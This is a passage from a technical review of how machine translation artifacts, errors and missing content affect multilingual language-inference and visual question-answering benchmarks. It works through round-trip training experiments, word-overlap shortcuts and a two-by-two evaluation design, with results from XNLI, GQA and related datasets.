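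Dash and colleagues then had a large language model rephrase the translation. The new version has the correct name for the coffee maker, but the question is now what drink people *usually* brew in a French press. Anyone who knows what a French press is can answer that without the photograph. The change is easy to miss because the text is fluent and the answer is still right, but the question is a poorer test of whether a model can use an image.

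A translation artifact, by contrast, changes the model's behavior without changing the meaning of the text. *Translation Deserves Better* gives an example from xGQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset. A human translated an English question about a picture of animals into Korean. The Korean version asks whether the animals are all of the same species, and a machine translated it back into English. LXMERT, an English vision-language model, answered the original question correctly but the back-translated one incorrectly, even though the translation was correct.

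Whether a feature of the text counts as an artifact depends on the model, since the same rewording may change LXMERT's answer but not another model's. A single changed answer is weak evidence of an artifact, because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51 percent might switch to "no" after almost any rewording.

Missing content is information that speakers of a language would mention but an English source omits. *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training* (Buettner and Kovashka, 2024) gives an example in which a German caption has a "Heurigen bench", the kind found in Austrian wine taverns, where the English caption has a "table". Even a perfect translation of the English caption will still have "table". *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) uses the term "aboutness" for the information people care to convey, as distinct from its linguistic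 form.

Translated captions can lack content even when each one is correct and reads naturally. The difference is in P(t | v), the probability of each text given the picture, and can be seen only across many captions. In captioning, the text is the answer, so missing content changes the relation between input and answer, and better wording alone cannot fix this.

Translation errors, artifacts and missing content each need a different comparison. Comparing a translation with its source reveals errors. Running a model on both a source text and a faithful translation of it reveals artifacts. Finding missing content requires texts that native speakers wrote about the same pictures without seeing an English version.

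### Hard cases

A single word can separate an awkward translation from a wrong one. The German verb *tragen* means both "wear" and "carry", so a system might translate a question about a man's *Brille* as "Does the man wear spectacles?", which is a little old-fashioned but correct, or as "Does the man carry spectacles?" If his glasses are on his nose, the answer to the first question is "yes" and the answer to the second is arguably "no". A workable test is whether a competent reader looking at the picture would give the same answer to both versions. If so, the odd wording is translationese, and it becomes an artifact if it changes a model's behavior.

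Published error counts do not always follow this rule. The annotators for *Translation Deserves Better* marked mistranslations, additions, omissions, and problems of fluency and grammar. The last two can occur in a translation that preserves the meaning, so an error under this scheme is not always an error in the narrower sense of a changed meaning.

A translation error can also make a question easier. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts a test of AI agents to other languages, distinguishes literal but unnatural wording from content that the translating model invents. In one of its examples, a language model asked to translate a question into German wrote it in Italian and included the answer. A model tested on that item might score higher because of the bad translation.

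Gender and number are harder to classify, because even a correct translation may lose them. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", so "Is she holding an umbrella?" can be translated correctly into Turkish and return to English as "Is he holding an umbrella?" If the picture shows a woman with an umbrella and a man without one, the right answer has changed from "yes" to "no". Korean nouns can similarly leave open whether a question is about one dog or several. Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019), in *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*, write that a translation system has to "guess" the missing information in such cases, and propose supplying it from outside.

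For visual questions, the picture often contains the missing information, but a text-only translation system never receives the picture. The effect of a wrong guess also depends on the picture. If only one person is visible, a reader may understand whom a mistaken "he" refers to and give the intended answer anyway. The pronoun is still a translation error because it changes the English meaning.

### The argument that text origin causes a loss

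The claim that translation artifacts reduce a model's accuracy rests on four premises:

1. Translated text differs from original text even when its meaning is right.
2. Models use some of the features that differ.
3. The texts in training and in use differ in origin.
4. Translation errors and smaller amounts of data do not explain the loss.

Much of the support for the first premise comes from classifiers, and not all of them exclude clues from the topic as carefully as Koppel and Ordan's did. To measure how much such clues could contribute, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, propose sorting the texts into topics automatically and calculating how well topic alone would predict origin:

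topic floor = (1/N) × Σ max(originals in topic, translations in topic)

A classifier can sometimes tell originals from translations by topic alone. If one topic has three originals for every translation and another has the reverse, guessing the more common type for each topic gives 75 percent accuracy, so a classifier with that score would be no evidence of translationese. Round-trip translation largely answers this objection, because every question appears in both original and translated versions and the topics are the same. But whether translation leaves detectable differences still has to be checked for each translation system and language, since a better system may leave fewer.

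Sensitivity to any rewording could instead explain the second premise. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) describes question-answering models that change their answers when people rephrase a question. Its test set contains three human rephrasings for each of about 40,000 questions. If human paraphrases disturb a model as much as machine translations do, the problem is a general weakness with paraphrase, and translation is only one trigger. A convincing experiment would therefore include human paraphrases as a control, or show that training on translated text helps specifically with translated text.

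The third premise assumes a clean division between original and translated text, which real training data do not have. Kunz notes that the pretraining data of leading language models probably contain a great deal of machine-translated web text, especially in languages with fewer resources. A model's text component may therefore have been trained on plenty of translationese before it is fine-tuned on visual questions. The template questions in Hudson and Manning's GQA are also an odd standard, since a model trained on them might do badly on machine-translated questions only because these depart from the templates. The premise still holds in a weaker form, in that the proportions and kinds of text differ between fine-tuning and use. To show that translation in particular causes the loss in performance, researchers would also need questions that people wrote freely.

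The fourth premise requires careful control of both errors and data. In work on text-only tasks, *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) replaced each English training example with a round-trip version. Repeated sentences received the same translation each time, so the number of examples and the number of unique sentences stayed the same. One experiment in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) instead kept the originals and added a round-trip version through each target language, which turns k examples into k × (n + 1) for n languages. That may be a sensible way to build a better model, but any gain could come partly from the greater variety of sentences. Errors are harder to control than data, because someone has to read the translations and decide which ones preserve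 the meaning.

Even with both under control, the problem may lie in the original data. Training sets contain shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer without the reasoning the task is meant to test. In language inference, for example, high word overlap between two sentences is a clue that one follows from the other, and translating them separately can weaken this clue. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre acknowledge that one could regard the shortcut as the real artifact and its removal as a benefit of translation. The lower score on translated text would then be closer to the model's true ability than the inflated score on original text.

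Even if this objection is right, someone who uses the model through a translation system still faces the loss, but the objection affects how a developer should respond. Making translations sound more like the original training questions might restore the score by letting the model use the shortcut again, whereas removing the shortcut from the training data would address the model's weakness.

### The two-by-two test

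Training models on each kind of text and testing them on both can separate some of these explanations. Let A(T, E) be the accuracy of a model trained on text of origin T and tested on text of origin E, where O means original and M means machine-translated. *Translation Deserves Better* includes all four combinations for English visual questions. The figures below are invented.

| Training text | Tested on original | Tested on translated | Drop |
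|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A(O, O) = 80 | A(O, M) = 70 | 10 |
| Translated | A(M, O) = 75 | A(M, M) = 73 | 2 |

The drop for each model is its accuracy on original text minus its accuracy on translated text. The test compares the two drops:

I = [A(O, O) − A(O, M)] − [A(M, O) − A(M, M)]

In the example, I is 10 − 2 = 8 points. If translation only made the test questions harder, for instance by garbling some, both models would lose the same amount and I would be zero. If training on translations only produced a worse model, its accuracy would be lower by the same amount on both test sets, and I would again be zero. A positive I means the models do better on test text with the same origin as their training text, by more than these two effects can explain.

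We can estimate the size of the mismatch if we assume that the effects add up. Translated training text lowers the score by a points, translated test text lowers it by b points, and matching origins raise it by c points. The model trained on original text then drops by b + c points and the model trained on translated text by b − c, a difference of 2c. In the example, a is 1, b is 6 and c is 4, so the first model loses 10 points, 6 from harder test questions and 4 from the mismatch.

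Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues use three of the four cells to divide the loss differently:

information lost = [A(O, O) − A(M, M)] / 2

distribution shift = [A(M, M) − A(O, M)] / 2

They divide by two because a round trip involves two translations, which they assume contribute equally. The figures above give 3.5 and 1.5 points per translation. In the additive model, the undivided quantities are a + b and c − a. The second is therefore smaller than the effect of the mismatch if translated training text makes the model worse in general, and larger if it makes the model better. A researcher can separate the two effects by including A(M, O). Their "information lost" includes both real translation errors and the removal of superficial patterns that a model could have used as shortcuts.

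A positive I does not completely rule out translation errors. Suppose a system translates "French press" as "French media" in both the training and the test questions. A model trained on the translations can learn that "French media" refers to a coffee maker, but a model trained on correct text cannot. This increases I, even though the mistranslation is an error rather than an artifact. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the comparison on questions with human-checked translations, and by translating the test questions with a different system from the one used for training.

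The additive model is also only an approximation. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent or, in a multiple-choice test, fall much below the level of guessing, so the same difficulty can lower accuracy by different amounts near either end of the scale. The four scores vary by chance between training runs, and I combines the variation from all four. Measuring a difference of a point or two reliably therefore requires several runs for each kind of training text.

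Even a large and reliable I does not show which feature is responsible. It could be vocabulary, word order, or a shortcut present in only one version of the data. To find out, researchers have to change one feature at a time or test both models on examples where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The test does not measure missing content, because the original questions and their round-trip versions cover the same things. Measuring it would require questions or captions written by native speakers for the same images, and enough text originally written in their language to train a comparison model.

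## Text pairs translated separately: evidence from language inference

The most thorough experiments on translation artifacts use natural language inference, the text-only counterpart of visual language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A translator can word the two sentences inconsistently, which can mislead a model even when both translations are correct.

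Researchers usually train on MultiNLI, which has about 393,000 English pairs, and test on XNLI, which covers 15 languages. *XNLI* (2018) describes collecting 7,500 new English pairs by the same procedure as MultiNLI and hiring professional translators for the other languages. The translators worked on the premises and hypotheses separately, and the paper warns that the relation between two sentences might not survive translation. Later experiments showed that translation can also preserve the relation but remove the clue that models use to recognize it.

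### Shared words as a shortcut

The easiest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to leave some words out of the premise. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) quotes an example from MultiNLI, in which "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise:

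word overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

Here h and p are the sets of words in the hypothesis and the premise. All four words of "She turned to him" appear in the premise, so the overlap is 1.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found 2,158 entailments and 261 non-entailments. A model that predicts entailment for every such pair is therefore right 89 percent of the time. In 133 of the non-entailments, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can learn negation as a separate cue and still rely on word overlap.

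McCoy and colleagues then wrote pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four models trained on MultiNLI mostly scored below 10 percent on these pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent. In *UNMASK* (2026), the language model BERT still scores 84.6 percent on MultiNLI but only 9.5 percent on high-overlap pairs without entailment.

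BERT is an old, small model, and lexical generalization improves in larger models and with longer training (*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, 2022). But newer models are still sensitive to shared words. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with mostly the same words but a different meaning. The models often represented the original sentence as closer in meaning to the similarly worded one than to its paraphrase. Even models trained to compare meanings had trouble when only an attribute or a relation changed. The study measured internal representations, so it doesn't show how often a current model would answer an inference question wrongly.

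### One pair translated two ways

The table shows the pair from MultiNLI with two invented German versions. In one, the translator sees both sentences and uses the verb *sich zuwenden* in both. In the other, the translator works on the hypothesis alone and chooses *sich umdrehen*, which is also correct.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | 4 of 4 |
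| German, translated together | Schließlich wandte sie sich wieder ihm zu. | Sie wandte sich ihm zu. | 5 of 5 |
| German, translated separately | Schließlich wandte sie sich wieder ihm zu. | Sie drehte sich zu ihm um. | 4 of 6 |

In the last version, the verbs no longer match, so the sentences share only grammatical words. A German reader would still call the pair an entailment. A model that has learned to rely on shared words has less evidence for entailment and may predict "neutral".

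### Training on text with the same inconsistency

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre tested whether training on pairs with this inconsistency improves models' performance on XNLI. They made five versions of the MultiNLI training set: the original English, round-trip translations through Spanish or Finnish, and one-way translations into Spanish or Finnish. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, with systems they had trained on 48 million sentence pairs for Spanish and 7 million for Finnish.

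They then fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa, which handles English only, and XLM-R, which covers 100 languages. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy on the XNLI development set, averaged over all 15 languages. (The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.6 points.)

| Model and method | Original English | Round trip via Spanish | Round trip via Finnish | Spanish translation | Finnish translation |
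|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, translate-test | 77.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 | – | – |
| XLM-R, translate-test | 77.9 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| XLM-R, zero-shot | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

Models performed better when trained on any kind of translated text than when trained on the original. Round-trip translation of the training text through Finnish improved RoBERTa's score by 3.8 points for French and 7.1 for Hindi, but by only 0.2 for the untranslated English test text. XLM-R scored higher on machine-translated English after training on Finnish (80.5 percent) than after training on original English (77.9 percent), so in this experiment a mismatch between original and translated text hurt performance more than a mismatch in language.

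Zero-shot transfer also improved, although humans translated the test sentences and machines translated the training sentences. In both cases, the two sentences of a pair were translated separately.

### A test set that began in Spanish

To test whether training on translated data simply produces better models, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre built a test set originally written in Spanish. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper and a literature blog, and asked native speakers to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each. Professional translators and a machine translation system then each translated the 2,490 pairs into English. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy, with the range over the four translated training sets in the last column.

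| Test text | Trained on original English | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, original English | 90.5 | 89.7–90.4 |
| XNLI, Spanish by human translators | 85.5 | 86.5–87.5 |
| New set, original Spanish | 81.0 | 80.8–81.4 |
| New set, English by human translators | 77.5 | 78.3–78.8 |
| New set, English by machine | 78.5 | 78.9–79.4 |

Training on translated text helped on all three translated test sets but brought no clear gain or loss on original Spanish, given that results varied by about 0.3 points between runs. The benefit therefore depends on whether the test text is a translation, and it appears in both English and Spanish.

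The gains are smaller on the new set than on XNLI. For RoBERTa with machine-translated English, the best gain was 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 on the Spanish part of XNLI. One likely reason is that translate-test involves two translations on XNLI, from English by people and back by machine, but only one on the new set.

These results also count against the explanation that translations act as data augmentation, helping models learn by making the training examples more varied. Singh and colleagues gave this explanation in 2019 for their finding that replacing parts of the training examples with translations improved results. But in these experiments the translations replaced the original examples instead of adding to them, and greater variety should also have improved results on original Spanish. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre suggest that Singh and colleagues' method worked because a premise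 and a hypothesis in different languages share few words.

### What the models learned differently

English stress tests give some idea of what changed. Some check whether a superficial feature, such as shared words or a negation, distracts the model, and others require a specific skill. The table compares RoBERTa trained on the original English with RoBERTa trained on the same data translated into Finnish and back.

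| Stress test | Original English | Round trip via Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction by word overlap | 64.9 | 80.6 |
| Distraction by negation words | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| Understanding antonyms | 72.9 | 56.6 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 65.7 | 57.2 |

Training on translated data made the model much less dependent on shared words and negation, but much worse with antonyms and numbers. One possible reason it got worse with antonyms is that separate translation often produces two different words where the English repeated one. A model could learn from this that a different word usually doesn't change the meaning, which is wrong when the word is an antonym.

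The models' errors on XNLI also fit the overlap explanation. Each class contains a third of the pairs. When trained on the original English data, XLM-R predicted "entailment" for 32.4 percent of the English pairs but only 27.0 percent of the pairs in other languages, where it predicted "neutral" too often. When trained on the English data translated into Finnish and back, it predicted "entailment" for 33.1 percent of the pairs in other languages.

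To measure how much this skew lowers accuracy, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre added a constant to the model's score for each class and adjusted it until every class received the right share of answers. They call this a form of cheating because it uses the distribution of correct answers in the evaluation data, but it works as a diagnosis. RoBERTa trained on original English rose from 77.7 to 80.6 percent, while the version trained on round-trip translations rose only from 82.3 to 82.8. The correction reduced the advantage of training on translated text from 4.6 points to 2.2. For XLM-R in zero-shot transfer, it reduced the advantage of training on Finnish from 2.4 points to 1.4. About half of the benefit came from a better balance between the classes. The evidence that word overlap is the main cause is strong but indirect, because it comes from the models' behavior rather than from a count of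 shared words in the texts.

### The gap between languages

XNLI's English test sentences are original, but those in Thai, for example, are translations. A difference between a model's English and Thai scores can therefore reflect translation as well as language, though researchers commonly read it as the loss from moving the model from English to Thai. XLM-R trained on original English scored 10.0 points lower on average in the other 14 languages than in English. After training on Finnish, which is not an XNLI language, the difference was 7.3 points. More than a quarter of the apparent gap therefore disappeared without any training examples in the tested languages. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre conclude that XNLI had made XLM-R look worse at cross-lingual transfer than it was.

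On these tests, most of the benefit of translate-train came from training on translated text, whatever its language. The usual explanation is that a model benefits from training in the language of the test, but on Spanish test text, Spanish training was barely better than Finnish training, at 81.3 against 81.1 percent on the new set and 87.5 against 87.1 percent on XNLI.

The effect was much weaker in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. On the MLQA test set, round-trip training raised RoBERTa's translate-test score from 61.8 to 62.4 at best, and zero-shot transfer did not clearly improve. Results on a second test set, XQuAD, were inconclusive. The translators for both sets saw the relevant passage when translating a question, so they could keep the wording consistent. The small gain appeared in translate-test, where a machine translated questions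 and paragraphs separately.

### Later tests in Basque and Hebrew

For *XNLIeu*, Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) machine-translated XNLI into Basque, had professionals correct the translations, and wrote 621 original Basque pairs for comparison. Translate-train beat zero-shot transfer on both sets, but by about two points less on the original pairs.

They also fine-tuned the smaller version of XLM-R on original English and on machine translations into 14 other languages. Training on original English gave the highest accuracy on original Basque (65.3 percent) but the third-lowest on machine-translated Basque (69.0 percent). Training on translated Arabic gave lower accuracy than English on original Basque (61.9 percent) but higher accuracy on machine-translated Basque (71.2 percent).

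However, a score on 621 pairs is uncertain by a few points, and translation is not the only difference between the original and translated pairs. The writers of the original pairs had instructions to avoid known shortcuts, and their entailed hypotheses shared no more words with the premise than their contradictions did. In the translated pairs, word overlap was still highest for entailment, so translation does not completely remove this clue.

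A larger comparison in Hebrew is harder to interpret. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) built 173,460 pairs from existing Hebrew collections of questions, summaries and paraphrases. They fine-tuned models on a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI and tested them on these pairs. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three classes equally. On average, the three weakest of six generative models gained between 0.01 and 0.19, while the three strongest lost between 0.26 and 0.29.

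Most of that loss can be explained more simply by differences in how the neutral pairs were made than by translation. After the training, the strongest models labeled 59 to 75 percent of neutral pairs as contradictions, up from 2 or 3 percent. Keinan and Tsarfaty had made these pairs by combining a premise with a sentence from another document on a similar topic, whereas people wrote MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses specifically for each premise. A model could therefore learn a different boundary between "neutral" and "contradiction" from MultiNLI even if the dataset had been written in Hebrew. The same models lost only 0.02 to 0.11 in accuracy at telling entailment from contradiction.

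### Six tasks

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues extended this work to six tasks in 2023, using NLLB for translation. Besides XNLI, they used PAWS-X (deciding whether two similar sentences are paraphrases), MARC (predicting the star rating of an Amazon review), XCOPA (everyday reasoning about causes), XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a short story) and EXAMS (high-school exam questions).

One change tried with RoBERTa in the translate-test setup added round-trip translations of the training examples to the original English data. The other left RoBERTa's training unchanged and adapted NLLB to translate all parts of a test example together.

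| Task | No change | Round-trip text added | Parts translated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 79.9 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| PAWS-X | 87.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| MARC | 57.6 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| XCOPA | 72.9 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| XStoryCloze | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| EXAMS | 36.3 | 36.2 | 36.3 |

The last column gives the most direct evidence that inconsistent translation is harmful. A version of NLLB adapted to the same data but translating one sentence at a time reached only 80.8 percent on XNLI, so translating the parts together accounts for three points of the gain. Some of that difference may come from fewer translation errors, since context also helps a system choose the right meaning of a word. Using both changes gave 85.9 percent, barely more than round-trip training alone, which suggests that they largely solve the same problem.

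The reviews in MARC are not translations, and rating a review does not depend on matching a premise with a hypothesis. The 1.2-point gain on MARC therefore suggests that machine-translated wording itself lowers performance, although the added variety in the training data could also explain the gain.

EXAMS did not benefit. DeBERTa, a stronger English model, scored about ten points higher on it and also gained nothing from the two changes combined, so the low score is not the reason. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues found that translation did the most harm to OpenBookQA, a similar set of English science questions. It contains technical terms that are hard to translate, and many answer options are unnatural or too short to translate correctly on their own, and training on translated text cannot restore information lost in translation.

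Translate-train also helped on fewer tasks than earlier work had suggested. Compared with zero-shot transfer, it raised XLM-R's accuracy by 4.2 points on XNLI, 3.6 on PAWS-X and 2.1 on XStoryCloze. It made almost no difference on MARC, and it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on XCOPA and 0.8 on EXAMS. The researchers split the loss from translation into lost information and distribution shift. Lost information was usually the larger part, and distribution shift was greatest on XNLI. They trained only once per setting for this analysis, so the exact sizes are uncertain. XNLI appears to be an extreme case, and its gains are a poor guide to results on other tasks.

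### What carries over to images

In visual inference, the premise is a picture, so it shares no words with the hypothesis that separate translation could remove as a clue. Clues within the hypothesis can still affect the answer. Even after translation and professional correction, the Basque word *ez* ("no" or "not") makes up 1.61 percent of the words in XNLIeu's contradictions, but only 0.33 percent in its neutral hypotheses. Keinan and Tsarfaty trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone from the translated Hebrew set, and it chose the right label 57.8 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for guessing. A vision-language model could learn similar clues and make less use of the picture. A faithful translation that changes "The man is not awake" to "The man is asleep" would then remove a word the model relies on. These figures come from text-only data, so they do not show how large the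 effect is in visual inference.

In visual question answering, the question and the answer are both text, so translating them separately can produce different words for the same thing. Suppose an English training question is "Is the cat on the sofa or the rug?" and the answer is "sofa". A model can learn that the answer is often a word in the question. If a machine translation of a similar test question has "couch" instead, the correct label is still "sofa", but the question no longer contains it. In multiple-choice tests, separately translated answer options can also stop matching the wording of the question or of each other.

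Changpinyo and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency while building MaXM. For all but yes-or-no questions, they machine-translated each answer back into the caption's language and used a program to check whether it still appeared in the original caption. For English captions, which needed no translation, 99.9 percent of answers passed. In the other languages, the share ranged from 27.5 percent in Thai to 53.7 percent in Hindi.

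Grammatical agreement causes some of these failures. English "white" has a single form, while Romanian has the masculine *alb* and the feminine *albă*. The check removed 68 percent of the questions with *alb* because the object needed the feminine form. A translation system that receives only the word "white" cannot determine which form is needed. The check also rejects correct synonyms, so the pass rates are not accuracy rates, and they describe the data rather than any model's performance on it.

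Charts and tables add a third place for inconsistency, since the picture itself contains words. A German chart might label a bar *Umsatz* ("revenue") while the translated question uses *Erlöse*, which can mean the same thing. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a multilingual test set of questions about charts and tables, avoids this with a shared dictionary. A program inserts each label's dictionary translation into the redrawn picture, the question and the answer, so all three use the same word.

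## Visual question answering with translated questions

In language inference, much of the harm from translating two sentences separately comes from the loss of shared words between them. A visual question normally has no paired sentence, so any effect of translation must come mostly from the question's wording. *Translation Deserves Better* contains the main experiments on this effect.

### Training on original and round-trip questions

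The main comparison covers twelve models, of which four are multilingual (mUNITER, xUNITER, UC2 and M3P) and eight accept only English. Ten have between 116 and 377 million parameters. The other two, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, each contain a large language model and have about four billion parameters, of which fine-tuning updates only about 190 million.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on GQA's 943,000 English training questions and another on the same questions translated into German and back with the translation system NLLB. When translating into German, NLLB drew each word at random from the most likely candidates, which together held 90 percent of the probability. When translating back, it searched for the most probable English sentence. The random step probably makes the resulting questions more varied than ordinary machine translations.

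Both copies then answered the xGQA test questions, which Google Translate had translated into English from seven languages. Average accuracy was 51.82 percent for models trained on the original questions and 53.14 percent for models trained on the round-trip translations.

| Language of the test questions before Google Translate | Trained on original questions | Trained on round-trip questions | Gain |
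|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 50.84 | 53.28 | 2.44 |
| Mandarin | 49.99 | 52.19 | 2.20 |
| Korean | 50.58 | 52.47 | 1.89 |
| Bengali | 51.01 | 52.11 | 1.10 |
| Indonesian | 52.17 | 53.06 | 0.89 |
| German | 54.10 | 54.80 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese | 54.02 | 54.10 | 0.08 |

The three languages with the lowest scores gained the most. English translated from German or Portuguese probably stays closer to the original English question, so those two languages had less to gain.

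All twelve models improved on average, by between 0.90 points (InstructBLIP) and 2.06 points (mUNITER). Of the 84 combinations of model and language, 79 improved, and the five exceptions were all in Portuguese. Models that contain a large language model also improved. BLIP-2 gained 1.32 points, and LLaMA-Adapter-V2, a thirteenth model that the researchers tested separately, gained 1.41.

These scores come from one training run per model. The researchers also trained every model three times, and averaging those scores gives a rise from 51.7 to 53.2 percent. (The study prints 52.13 as the second average, which doesn't match the scores it lists for the individual models.)

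The gain changes the ranking of transfer methods. For the four multilingual models, translate-train averaged 51.6 percent and ordinary translate-test 51.3, but translate-test with round-trip training averaged 52.9. Translate-train also has a mismatch, because the models trained on machine translations and were tested on questions translated by people.

### The two-by-two test

The researchers also put the English test questions through a round trip, which supplies all four scores for the two-by-two test.

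| Training questions | Tested on original English | Tested on round-trip English | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.91 | 50.37 | 6.54 |
| Round-trip | 55.13 | 52.81 | 2.32 |

The difference between the two drops, I, is 4.22 points, which suggests that matching origins helped. It varies little across the twelve models, from 3.91 for VisualBERT to 4.65 for VL-BERT.

If we assume that a mismatch lowers scores equally in both directions, it accounts for half of I, or 2.11 points (32 percent) of the 6.54-point drop. The other 4.43 points then come from harder questions.

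But if models trained on round-trip questions score lower on original ones (55.13 against 56.91) only because their training data contain errors, the mismatch between training and test questions accounts for the whole 4.22 points, or 65 percent of the drop. The four scores are not enough to determine which assumption is right. Switching to round-trip training questions recovers 2.44 points on round-trip English, or 37 percent of the drop.

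NLLB translated both the training and the test questions here, so the models could have learned some of its regular errors. When the test questions come from Google Translate instead, models trained on original questions score 5.09 points lower than on original English, and models trained on round-trip questions score 1.99 points lower. I falls to 3.10, and the mismatch accounts for 30 percent of the drop if it lowers scores equally in both directions. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on using the same translation system for the training and test questions.

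### Korean questions that changed an answer

To see which questions produce the gain, two native speakers checked 200 Korean test questions that Google Translate had translated into English. The researchers chose questions that UC2 answered wrongly after training on original text and correctly after training on round-trip text. Both trained versions had also answered the untranslated English question correctly, so difficulty alone did not explain the wrong answers. More than 60 percent of the translations had no crucial error.

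Small changes of wording sometimes reversed a confident answer. UC2 gave "no" a probability of 99 percent for "Is the bag that is not empty sitting on top of a bed?" and "yes" a probability of 99 percent for the translation, "Is there a non-empty bag lying on the bed?" When "Is the doorway behind the dark vehicle?" became "Is there a doorway behind a dark vehicle?", the answer changed from "yes" at 90 percent to "no" at 59 percent. Korean has no articles, so a translation system has to guess whether a question is about a particular doorway or any doorway. The answers changed in both directions, so a simple tendency to answer "no" to questions that begin with "Is there" cannot explain the changes.

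The figure of 60 percent is approximate, because some labels in the published examples are doubtful. The Korean word *bae* can mean "boat" or "belly", and a question about shirts and boats was translated back into English as "Are the shirt and belly the same color?" The annotators marked no error. They also marked none when "Is the plate to the left of a girl?" became "Is the plate on the girl's left?", though the girl's left is on the viewer's right if she faces the camera. Yet they counted "Where in the image is the leather sofa?" as a mistranslation of "In which part of the image is the leather couch?" A person might well answer "on the right" to both, but UC2 answered "right" to the original and "living room" to the translation.

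There is also no count of the opposite cases, in which only the model trained on original text was right. Any two training runs disagree on some questions, especially when the model is nearly undecided. In a German example, UC2 gave "yes" a probability of only 52 percent for a question about a blender, and its answer changed to "no" when the translation had "mixer" instead. If the opposite cases are also mostly free of errors, many of the 200 could be due to chance.

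### Which translated questions cause trouble

The gain should be largest on the questions that look most translated. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell GQA's original questions from machine-translated ones. It was right 87 percent of the time on questions it had not seen in training. They then scored all the Google-translated test questions and split them in half.

| Training questions for VL-BERT | Accuracy on the half that looks original | Accuracy on the half that looks translated |
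|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.56 | 48.60 |
| Round-trip | 53.85 | 51.98 |

Round-trip training added 3.38 points on the half of the questions that look translated and only 0.29 on the other half. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from features of the text rather than from better training in general. It is weaker evidence that those features don't change the meaning, since a garbled question also looks unlike an original one. The researchers did not check whether errors were equally common in both halves.

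The half that looks translated also has a slightly lower type-token ratio within each question (92.5 against 95.1 percent) and a lower lexical density (48.4 against 49.8 percent). At the xGQA average of 8.5 words per question, the difference in type-token ratio amounts to one extra repeated word in every four or five questions. That seems too little to explain a five-point accuracy gap, so word order and sentence structure probably matter more.

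Another analysis looked inside VisualBERT. The researchers took the vectors from its second-to-last layer for the training questions and for the test questions, and measured the distance between the two sets:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Here μ is the average vector of a set, Σ is its covariance matrix (how the vectors spread around the average), and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For all seven languages, the translated test questions were closer to the round-trip training questions than to the original training questions. This was already true before fine-tuning, so the model did not need to learn the difference from GQA. The distances fit the accuracy results, but they do not show that the difference causes wrong answers.

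### Other translation systems and pivot languages

Next, the researchers varied the translation system. They made round-trip training questions through German with small and large versions of NLLB and of M2M-100, an older multilingual translation model. They also used each system to translate the test questions into English. The table gives the average accuracy of the twelve models.

| Training questions | Google test | M2M small test | M2M large test | NLLB small test | NLLB large test |
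|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.92 | 45.64 | 47.79 | 49.53 | 50.62 |
| Round trip, M2M small | 51.25 | 48.85 | 49.39 | 50.06 | 50.55 |
| Round trip, M2M large | 52.31 | 49.37 | 50.43 | 50.94 | 51.48 |
| Round trip, NLLB small | 52.75 | 48.73 | 50.00 | 51.39 | 52.04 |
| Round trip, NLLB large | 53.18 | 48.59 | 50.04 | 51.65 | 52.52 |

Training on translated questions helped in 18 of 20 cases, including most of those in which different systems had translated the training and test questions. In both exceptions, the small M2M model, the weakest of the four translators, had translated the training questions. Its German-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 30.8 on a standard set of translated talks, compared with 43.0 for the large NLLB model.

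Translating the training and test questions with matching systems also helps, but translation quality can matter more than an exact match. Training questions from the large M2M model worked best on test questions from the small M2M model, and the same was true of the large and small NLLB models.

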